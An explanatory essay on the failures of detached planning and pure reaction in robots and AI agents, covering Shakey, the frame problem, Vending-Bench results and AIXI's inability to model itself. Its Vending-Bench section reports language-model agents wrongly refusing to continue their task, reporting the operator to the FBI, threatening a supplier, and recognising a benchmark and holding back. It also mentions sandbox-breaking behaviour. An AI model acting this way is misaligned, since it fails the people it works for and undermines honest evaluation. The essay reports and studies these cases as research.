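# The dangers of detached planning and of over-reaction in robots and AI agents

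## What it means for a robot to plan, to react and to be part of its surroundings

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. Kaelbling's *Representation in Situated Agents* gives as examples a mobile robot, a factory controller and a piece of software that schedules meetings. The builders of an agent must decide how it will choose its actions. A deliberative agent reasons ahead with an internal model of the world. A reactive agent maps what it senses now directly to an action, with little or no look-ahead. Either method can do harm, and robot builders have disagreed about the right mix since the mid-1980s. Builders of agents based on large language models now face the same choice.

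A robot that carries coffee across a busy room might be built as a pure planner. It looks at the room once from the doorway, records where the tables and people are, computes the shortest clear path to the far side, and drives that path. During the few seconds it spends computing, a woman gets up and steps into a gap between two tables, where the path will run. Nothing in the robot's procedure makes it look again, so it drives into her.

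Without the map and the plan, the robot might have only one rule: stop if the sensor detects something within half a metre, otherwise roll forward. It will probably not hit the woman, but stopping can also be dangerous. *Agent Design Space* (artint.info) points out that a robot has momentum and cannot halt at once, and that people walking behind may run into it if it brakes suddenly. The rule also fails when the sensor is wrong. Ultrasound can glance off a smooth surface as light does off a mirror, so that the reading shows open floor where there is an obstacle. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) names this as a cause of collisions in reactive robots. Because this robot has no memory, it cannot take into account that a wall was there a moment ago.

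### The sense-model-plan-act cycle

The planner in the example follows what Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called the sense-model-plan-act framework. A program turns sensor readings into a world model, which is the agent's record of how things are and its means of predicting what its actions will do. A planner searches that model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the motors carry out the sequence. Gat stresses that information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors, and that carrying out the plan resembles running a computer program. Researchers therefore concentrated on modelling and planning and treated execution as the easy part.

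The best-known robot of this kind is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an electronics rack on wheels with a sensor assembly on top. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*), and a radio link connected it to the computer that did its reasoning. It operated in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks and wedges, which the team painted red, grey or white because black paint reflected too little light back to the range-finder.

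Shakey's world model consisted largely of statements in formal logic, such as that the robot is at certain coordinates, door 1 is open, or the box is in room 2. The planning program, STRIPS, described each action by what must be true beforehand, what stops being true afterwards and what becomes true. Kuipers and colleagues illustrate this with toy blocks. To move block A from block C to block B, A must be on C, and neither A nor B can have anything on top. After the move, the program deletes "A is on C" and "B is clear" from the model and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". By chaining such updates, STRIPS could plan a long errand before the robot moved.

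Once Shakey had a model of its surroundings, Brooks observed, its planner "could ignore the actual world", which made the method both attractive and dangerous. In Shakey's rooms this was mostly harmless, because little moved. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) conceded in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* that research up to then had dealt with "simple" plans, meaning linear sequences of actions, by single robots, for single goals, in static environments. The experimenters did sometimes send in what Brooks calls a gremlin, who secretly moved a block, though usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey would not perceive the move itself, but might notice later if the block mattered to what it was doing. Until then its model was stale: correct when the robot made it, but no longer accurate. Stanford's Cart, another early robot, failed without a gremlin, because the shadows moved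 with the sun and the program that estimated the robot's position lost track of it.

Shakey could, however, adjust its plan while carrying it out. Its top layer of software, PLANEX, compared the robot's progress with what the plan required, detected when something had gone wrong and replanned from that point. It could also skip ahead if the robot was closer to the goal than expected. Kuipers and colleagues, among them two of the robot's builders, call this ability critically important. So Brooks's remark applies to the planner but not to the whole robot. Shakey's main weakness was its slowness. Brooks recalls that robots of this generation ran painfully slowly even with the most powerful computers at hand, and spent most of the time on perception and on building the model. A robot that slow can recover when a block has been moved, but it is unlikely to respond in time when a woman stands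 up.

### Acting directly on what the sensors detect

A purely reactive agent is a function from percepts (what the sensors deliver at this moment) to actions. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents' *Acting with Reasoning* places it at one end of a range, opposite an agent with a model so good that it can ignore its percepts and work out where it is from its own movements, a method called dead reckoning. In dead reckoning, small errors from a wheel that slips or is slightly the wrong size add up until the estimate is useless. The robot Shakey had this problem, and its builders used the dark baseboards along the walls to correct its estimated position.

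Shakey also contained something close to a reactive agent. Its routine for going through a door was a short table of conditions and actions, which the program scanned from the top until it found a condition that held. If the robot was in front of the door and the door was open, it went through. If it was only near an open door, it lined itself up. If it was near the door but had not yet determined whether it was open, it took a picture. If the door was closed, it reported failure. Otherwise, it drove towards the door. After each action the program went back to the top of the table. If the robot drifted out of line, it needed no new plan, because a different row applied on the next pass. Brooks and others later built whole robots on reactive principles.

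The door routine is an example of closed-loop control, in which the agent corrects each action by fresh observation. Open-loop control means acting without checking the results. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepts open-loop behaviour for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings but rejects it for intelligent agents anywhere else, because one surprise spoils every step after it. If a robot turns down the wrong corridor and the plan's next step is "forward ten metres", it still goes forward ten metres. Gat reports that laboratories call the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

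### A rational choice with a bad result

One might hope that a sufficiently rational planner would avoid all this. It depends on what "rational" means, and the strict definition promises less than the everyday word. A strictly rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its own model:

a* = argmax E[U | a, model]

Here a is an action the agent can take, and U (utility) is a number that measures how good an outcome is. E is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by the model's probability for each. "Argmax" selects the action with the largest average, and a* is that action.

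Suppose the coffee robot scores 10 for going straight through the gap if the gap is clear, −1,000 if it hits someone, and 8 for taking the slower but safe route round the tables. The robot's model, made when the gap was empty, gives a probability of 0.001 that someone is now standing there. The direct route then has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, which is more than 8, so the strictly rational robot goes straight. Suppose, however, that in a room this busy the real probability is 0.05. The direct route is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. The robot made no error of reasoning, because it maximised expected utility according to its model, and the definition does not require the model to be true. More computing power would not have helped, because the robot would have calculated the same answer from the same model.

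The example also shows a weakness in building the model first and planning afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls a control problem separable if the agent can find the best action by first finding the best model and then using only that model. Most control problems are not separable. If the robot has the correct probability of 0.05 but settles on the most likely model of the room before it plans, it will treat the gap as empty and drive through. To go round, it has to consider the unlikely possibility that the gap is not empty when it decides what to do.

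The formula treats the choice as instantaneous, but reasoning takes time. artint.info distinguishes perfect rationality, which ignores limits on computing resources, from bounded rationality, which means choosing the best action the agent can find within those limits. It gives the example of a program that can return its best answer so far at any moment. The answer improves the longer the program runs, but the penalty for delay grows steadily. With the values in that example, the agent does best to think for about 2.5 units of time and then act. If it thinks for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had given its initial guess immediately.

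### Four things that "planning" runs together

People who describe agents as planners or reactors tend to treat four properties as one: how much the agent reasons, how often it checks its surroundings, how far ahead it aims, and whether its model of the world includes itself. An agent can be strong in one of these and lack another entirely.

Reasoning and observing are easy to distinguish. A washing machine on a simple timer does neither, while a robot that replans from new camera images ten times a second does a lot of both. The amount of reasoning also depends on when it is counted. An agent can reason before it has to act and then look up each move in a table, which artint.info lists under offline reasoning. Such an agent does very little reasoning while acting, even if the table took many hours to compute.

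An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. A myopic agent has a very short horizon, in the simplest case a single step. Other agents look a fixed number of steps ahead, only as far as the goal, or ahead with no end point. An agent with a long horizon doesn't have to do elaborate reasoning at the moment it acts. For example, artint.info describes the module that keeps a legged robot upright as having an infinite horizon, because the robot must keep its balance for as long as it operates. Yet balancing is one of the most reflex-like tasks in robotics.

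A reactive agent's behavior can still serve a goal. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a compiler, Gapps, that takes a top-level goal and rules for breaking goals into subgoals, and produces a circuit. The running program is reactive, but its responses serve the goal because the compiler worked out the connection beforehand. Saying that an agent "has" a long-range goal can therefore mean either that the agent represents the goal and reasons from it, or only that someone else arranged for its behavior to serve the goal.

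An agent's model of the world can also include the agent itself. Shakey's model recorded the robot's position, which is a minimal self-model. A planner can have a map of the room accurate to the millimetre and still be unable to predict what happens to its own plans if its battery dies or somebody rewrites its program.

### Two meanings of "embedded"

Researchers call agents "embedded" in two largely unrelated senses. Kaelbling and Rosenschein use the word for computer systems that sense and act on their environments while monitoring complex, changing conditions. Brooks used a related term, calling robots "situated" when the here and now of the world directly influences their behaviour. A clearer label for this is "closely coupled", meaning that the agent's actions depend heavily and quickly on what it senses.

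More recent theoretical work uses "embedded agent" for an agent considered as a physical part of the world it reasons about, which the world can change or destroy. This is very different from Kaelbling and Rosenschein's sense of the term. They model the agent and its environment as two interacting machines, each with an internal state that varies with the signals it gets from the other. In their model, a falling shelf can affect the agent only through a signal, whereas a real shelf can crush the computer the agent runs on. AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a planning agent, separates agent and world in the same way.

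Agents can be more or less closely coupled to their surroundings, and engineers can tighten the coupling with better sensors and faster control. But every agent built so far is physically part of the world, whether or not its model represents this. A robot vacuum cleaner can be closely coupled to the carpet without representing anything about itself. Shakey was only loosely coupled to its rooms, and its planner ran on a remote computer, connected by radio, that no falling block could hit. That computer was still part of the physical world, since it sat in a building and depended on a power supply.

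### Pure types and present-day agents

Hardly any working system is purely deliberative or purely reactive. Even the thermostat described on artint.info is not purely reactive. It switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is hot, but at a comfortable temperature it leaves the heating as it was, so its action depends on a little memory as well as on the current temperature. The pure types are still useful to consider because each shows one kind of failure in isolation. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, lists oscillation and unsafe reflexes among the typical faults of reactive designs, and stale plans and missed planning deadlines among those of deliberative designs. He considers the most practical template to be a hybrid architecture, in which a slow planning part and a fast reactive part share control.

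His subject is software more than robots. In a language-model agent, a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web or running a program. The older terms don't quite fit such agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, report the traditional view that a deliberative agent holds a symbolic representation of its environment, while a reactive one has condition-action rules and no internal representation. STRIPS fits the first description well, but a language model fits neither, because it works from its input text and whatever training left in its weights. For both kinds of machine, we can still ask whether the agent reasons ahead before it acts and whether it checks afterwards.

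Software agents that work on web pages face the same trade-off between planning and reacting as robots do. artint.info uses the example of a program that arranges holidays, where a hotel can fill up while the program is deciding. If a language-model agent doing this job reads the availability page once and then reasons at length about the ideal itinerary, it may try to book a room that has gone. If it acts on each page as it comes, it may buy the flights before finding out that there is nowhere to stay.

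## How plans fail when the world changes

The holiday program tries to book a room that is no longer available, and the coffee robot drives into a woman. Both failures follow the same sequence. The agent observes, reasons and then acts on what it observed, but that information gets older while it reasons and while it carries out the plan.

Suppose the coffee robot looks at the room, plans for ten seconds and then drives for fifty. If the woman stands up four seconds after the look, the plan is wrong before the robot sets off, and a second look from the doorway would reveal the change. If she stands up thirty seconds after the look, the robot is already driving, so a second look from the doorway would have come too early and only an observation on the way can detect the change. A faster computer shortens the planning and so removes most of the risk of a change before departure, but the room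 can still change during the fifty seconds of driving. A robot can also get lost in a room where nobody moves, if it misjudges its own movements and never checks its position.

### How quickly a plan goes stale

A calculation with invented numbers, purely for illustration, gives a feel for the speed. Suppose a plan rests on n facts, each of which lapses at a constant rate of r per second, independently of the others. One fact survives t seconds with probability e^(−rt), so the probability that all n survive is

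(e^(−rt))^n = e^(−nrt)

With n = 5 and r = 0.01, each fact lasts 100 seconds on average, but the first lapse comes after an average of 1/(nr) = 20 seconds. The probability that all five facts still hold is about 61% after 10 seconds and about 5% by the end of a one-minute errand.

If the coffee robot's plan depends on five gaps staying clear, the plan has a 61% chance of still being accurate when the robot sets off. Even if the robot looks again at that moment and finds all five gaps clear, the probability that they all stay clear for the whole fifty-second drive is only about 8%. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the robot needs each gap only until it has passed through. If it passes one gap every ten seconds, the probability that every gap stays clear long enough, counted from the original look, is about 14%, compared with 5% if all five had to stay clear until the end of the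 drive.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic because facts about a real room tend to stop being true together, as when a party of six gets up to leave and blocks three gaps at once. In the extreme case, a single kind of event, with a rate of 0.01 per second, makes all five facts false. The plan then has a 55% probability of surviving 60 seconds, even though each individual fact is as likely to fail as before.

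An average rate can mislead too. If nothing ever moves in half of the rooms, and facts lapse at 0.02 per second in the other half, the average is still 0.01 per second. After a minute, the plan is intact in all of the still rooms but in only about 0.2% of the busy ones. If builders test a robot on quiet mornings, it could look very safe, but its plans could fail when the rooms get busy. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't affect when facts lapse, but people step aside for a robot or crowd around to look at it.

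### Errors that build up without any outside change

A robot that navigates by dead reckoning drifts off course even in an empty building, at a rate that depends on the kind of error. Suppose random wheel slip adds an error of about 5 centimetres per metre. Slips in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the distance and reaches about 50 centimetres after 100 metres. A constant heading error of one degree doesn't cancel, and over the same distance it puts the robot 1.75 metres to one side, enough to miss a door. Better planning reduces neither error, because the planner has no information about either.

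The usual solution is to combine prediction with sensing. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes filtering, in which the agent models the noise in its predictions and sensors, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the new state from both. In the simplest case, where the errors follow bell curves with variances p (prediction) and s (sensor), the combined estimate has variance ps/(p + s). If a robot's predicted position is typically off by 50 centimetres and its sighting of a landmark is typically off by 10, the combined estimate has a typical error of just under 10 centimetres.

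Filtering depends on the agent judging fairly well how unreliable its predictions are. If it trusts them too much, it can check its surroundings regularly and still act on a false picture. The sensor reading gets a weight of p/(p + s) in the new estimate, where p and s are the error variances the agent assumes for its prediction and its sensor. If a robot wrongly assumes its prediction is accurate to 1 centimetre, a landmark reading can get a weight of only about 1%, and the robot continues almost as if it had not looked.

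### The frame problem

An agent also has to predict what its actions will change and what they will not. The frame problem is how it can know which of its beliefs an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a difficulty faced by programs that reason in formal logic. If such a program moves a blue block, it cannot conclude that the block is still blue unless an axiom states that moving a thing does not alter its colour. It needs similar axioms for picking the block up and for handing it to someone. A general rule that blue things stay blue would not work, because the agent may later have to paint one red. With 100 properties and 20 kinds of action, the program could need 2,000 of these "frame axioms".

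STRIPS, Shakey's planner, avoided the need for so many axioms by using a default rule that an action changes only what its description lists. But actions also have side effects that nobody listed. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this problem with a story about three robots.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not work out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb, which then goes off.

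Its designers build a successor, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts to prove how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, apparently doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and then the bomb goes off.

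R1 fails because it assumes that nothing changes except what it meant to change. The other two fail because they run out of time to check that assumption before the bomb explodes. More knowledge would not have saved them. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that number in time among countless others, such as those about the noise of the wheels and the absence of elephants. The designers cannot solve this by adding statements about relevance. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky's objection that in ordinary logic a new axiom can only add conclusions, so the program would still derive all the unwanted ones, plus more about how irrelevant they are.

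One remedy of the time was to give a program stereotypes of familiar situations, which directed its attention to certain features and let it assume the rest. Dennett thought this worked as long as events matched the stereotype. When they did not, such programs could not recover gracefully, and he compared them to insects that continue a fixed routine after it has stopped making sense.

### How much learned models have changed

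Training on an enormous amount of text gives a large language model expectations about wagons and bombs, without anyone writing frame axioms or the model needing a separate proof for each expectation. Given R1's plan, a current model would very probably point out that the bomb will come too. That is weak evidence, though, because Dennett's story is famous and probably in the training text.

Some researchers now train world models directly. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes the aim in terms close to the frame problem: an agent needs to know what changes, what stays constant and what its actions will lead to. Its example is an architecture from Yann LeCun that learns to predict the features that matter for a decision instead of every pixel. If this works, training will succeed where R2D1's labels failed, because the agent will never have to consider most irrelevant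 implications.

The evidence for physical robots is mixed. Sifakis holds that today's agents fail when they face the unpredictability of the physical world, but Anthropic claims that its model Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots substantially better than its predecessors, even on tasks outside its training. The announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. These are the developer's own results. The robot also causes nearly all the changes in tasks like these, so they are a poor guide to how it would cope in a busy café.

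Whether the frame problem remains also depends on how one defines it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. A trained network might have that sensitivity without anyone being able to explain how, which would satisfy many engineers but leave the philosophical problem largely unchanged. Wheeler also discusses Hubert Dreyfus's diagnosis that the problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

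Robot builders had a practical version of the same idea. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date, and that the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". This is good advice about facts the agent can look up, but it would not have helped R1, which had to know where the bomb would end up before it pulled the wagon.

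An agent cannot work out the current state of the world from general knowledge of how the world works. A language model contains a great deal of information about deliveries, but an agent cannot use it to work out whether a particular box has arrived.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, tests this kind of bookkeeping by having language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by e-mail, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person on the spot, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula computes sales from price, weekday, season and weather. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

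Each step is simple, but it is hard to keep going for 2,000 messages when the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history and has to store anything older in notes. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, which is cash plus unsold goods at wholesale price. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played it once, for five hours.

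| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but in its worst run it did not sell a single item. When runs collapsed, it was usually because the agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date, which it had received by e-mail after ordering. It then told a second agent to stock the machine, but the goods often came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the arrival e-mail or checking the inventory again later.

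The agents assumed that something larger had gone wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. When it found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the products arrived, decided that the supplier had cheated it, and sent daily threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but then noticed that a delivery e-mail was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

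The agent in these runs formed its mistaken belief by a kind of dead reckoning. It assumed from the delivery date that the delivery had arrived, and it didn't check. It then received a correct observation, the error message. Like the robot that gives the landmark a weight of 1%, it kept its belief about the delivery, and it revised its beliefs about everything else.

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that lack of memory caused the failures. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day the model's memory filled up. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, versions with more memory did worse. Nine models with five runs each are not much data, and the gap between the morning and the actual delivery is a quirk of this simulation, though several quite different models had trouble with it.

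### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. False beliefs do more harm in this version, because suppliers can cheat, deliver late or go out of business. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, put GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428. The best models of 2026 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the 2025 test every model on average stopped selling before the end.

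Because the rules and tools changed, the dollar figures don't directly measure how much the models improved. The figures also reflect several skills at once. Andon Labs credits the top models with finding good prices as well as staying consistent, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. There is also much room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though no person has achieved that score.

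The old mistakes do less damage now, but they still happen. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, which Andon Labs attributed to the model trusting its environment too much. In September 2026, Andon Labs said that models still misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the correct price in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

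An agent can evidently lose money by doubting its surroundings as well as by trusting an outdated picture of them. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised its vending-machine benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier failed, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark includes such events on purpose, but it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth. The suspicion is not limited to vending machines. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

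### What replanning can repair

The obvious answer to most of the failures described so far is to look again and make a new plan. Shakey's software did this in the early 1970s when it detected that a step had gone wrong. Dennett suspected that people do it constantly. He thought we seldom paint ourselves into corners, perhaps less because we plan well than because we remember stories about fools who did and check our progress as we go.

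The benefit is large at the illustrative rates used earlier. A robot that replans from fresh images ten times a second acts on facts about a tenth of a second old, and the probability that any of its five facts has become false in that time is about 0.5%.

But this robot has to finish each plan in a tenth of a second. Suppose instead that planning takes 10 seconds, and that the agent checks its facts at the end and starts over if any have changed. The facts all still hold 61% of the time, so the agent needs 1.6 attempts on average, or about 16 seconds. If planning takes 60 seconds, the facts still hold only one time in twenty, and the agent spends an average of 20 minutes in the doorway. If it watches the room while it plans and starts over as soon as something changes, the average falls to a little over six minutes. Real planners can do better by keeping the parts of the old plan that still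 hold. Even so, replanning works well only if making a plan takes much less time than the facts take to change. Researchers have had to find out by experiment how often it is worth replanning.

Replanning also requires an agent to believe what it sees, and the vending agents with missing deliveries did not. It comes too late if a step can't be undone. If R1 had checked after every action, it would have seen the bomb on the wagon, but only after the wagon was out of the room.

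## Planners that leave themselves out of their picture of the world

R1 pulled the bomb out of the room because it missed a side effect of its own action. A planner can also overlook that the world can change the planner, a mistake researchers have studied mostly with mathematics. It can also overlook that people behave differently around a robot, which researchers have studied mostly with robots in crowds.

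### AIXI, an ideal planner

The mathematics concerns AIXI, an ideal reasoner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI assumes only that some computer program produces everything it will observe. It considers every such program, gives shorter ones more weight, drops those that contradict its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives this formula for the action at step k:

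aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a candidate program and ℓ(q) for its length in bits. The program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. U is a computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when U feeds them the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each percept consists of an observation o and a reward r. The percepts before step k have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else.

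The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the last step, m. AIXI looks ahead through the possible futures much as a chess player does, using alternating sums and maxima. Each sum averages over the percepts AIXI might receive, and each "max" reflects the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at that step. The "argmax" at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

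No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to examine infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without printing anything more. Theorists use it as a standard of perfect planning, so its blind spots are interesting.

### A player outside the game

In the formula, each program takes in actions and outputs percepts, which are its only influence on AIXI. The program cannot change how AIXI will choose its next action, because the formula fixes that in advance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, the rule that turns its history into actions. They compare AIXI, as others have, to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

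*Embedded Agency* names this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, whose game is real life. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than the world she lives in, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so events can change the way she thinks. Her own decision is also one of the facts she is trying to predict. AIXI resembles Alexei mathematically too. The worlds it considers are computable and it is not, so none of them can contain it.

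Putting the agent into its own model creates new difficulties. *Embedded Agency* illustrates one with an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. This reasoning is circular, but the agent will find the bad proof if it searches for long enough, because Löb's theorem allows one to prove a statement P by proving that a proof of P would make P true. One reader objected that a physical agent could never be certain of its own code or hardware, and that this uncertainty would give it a reason to keep looking.

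### The anvil problem

The anvil problem is that a robot that approximated AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer it runs on, to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses allow for the blow ending its thinking. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Rob Bensinger, finds fault with each of the obvious remedies.

Engineers could point a scanner at the robot's own circuits. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but it would still assume that damage to the circuits leaves its memories intact. Engineers could also punish the robot whenever it approached a cliff. AIXI would generalise well from these punishments, but it might notice that they come from a person with a button and then test whether cliffs are harmless when nobody is around. Finally, engineers could add a special "death" symbol to the percepts. However, a program that prints the robot's history and then "death"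 for ever is longer than some program that prints the same history and carries on as before. AIXI would therefore never strongly expect death before experiencing it.

Commenters on the dialogue disputed this. One, summarising conversations with Hutter, wrote that Hutter expects no trouble in practice, because the agent would watch its own body through its camera and so form a model of its hardware. Another imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. It could observe that it loses its senses and its influence wherever a machine is destroyed, and infer that the same would happen with the remaining machines. A parent pointed out that children make the same kind of mistake and survive because adults watch them.

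Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point at which an agent stops receiving percepts. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop printing, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like an endless state with a reward of 0. So AIXI has something that works like a concept of its own death, even though nobody wrote one into the formula.

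Because death has an implicit value of 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent seek death, although it normally makes no difference to an agent's choices. Suppose an agent that knows its environment perfectly expects a reward of 0.5 at each of ten further steps. Living is worth 5, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0. They also prove that if its rewards are always negative, it chooses such a death whenever it can.

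AIXI can learn how dangerous its world is only while it is alive. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 1% risk of death at every step. If the risk is real and AIXI happens to survive 500 steps, the odds it gives the dangerous hypothesis are multiplied by 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. Its belief in that hypothesis falls from 50% to about 0.7%, while the true risk at the next step is still 1%. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimated probability of death tends to 0 whatever the true risk is. AIXI can keep believing that jumping off a cliff is fatal only if it never jumps.

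None of this proves that AIXI would drop the anvil. It also doesn't prove that AIXI would expect a blow to its computer to end its percepts, because none of its hypotheses describes that computer as the thing that chooses its actions. AIXI may not learn this from experience either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and it can drop the anvil only once. AIXI's dualism is part of its definition, and its overconfidence after surviving danger has been proved, but the anvil story remains an argument about what an approximation of AIXI would do. The opposite worry, that a capable planner would protect itself too well because a destroyed agent cannot reach its goal, assumes that the agent knows it can be destroyed.

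### Joint AIXI

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI looks for programs that output the right percepts when given its actions as input, while joint AIXI looks for programs that output the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. A hypothesis then gains weight for predicting both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

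Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested this assumption mathematically in about the simplest possible environment, where every action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept merely repeats it. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule. But they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes consistently confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole correct series of percepts shrinks towards zero.

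An adversary would have to choose that sequence specifically to defeat the predictor, and no computer program could generate it. Wyeth and Hutter still consider this worst case because AIXI's real actions also come from a process outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions.

Normalising the agent's prior, which means rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1, restores some of the learning. For example, if the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a 0 and 0.1 to a 1, normalising turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalised joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. Normalising also has a drawback if one accepts Martin and colleagues' interpretation, because the missing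 0.6 in the example was the agent's estimate of the probability that it was about to die. After normalising, the agent gives no probability to its percepts stopping.

No one yet knows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. It might never produce the sequences that defeat it, and then the theorem about the simple environment would not matter much in practice.

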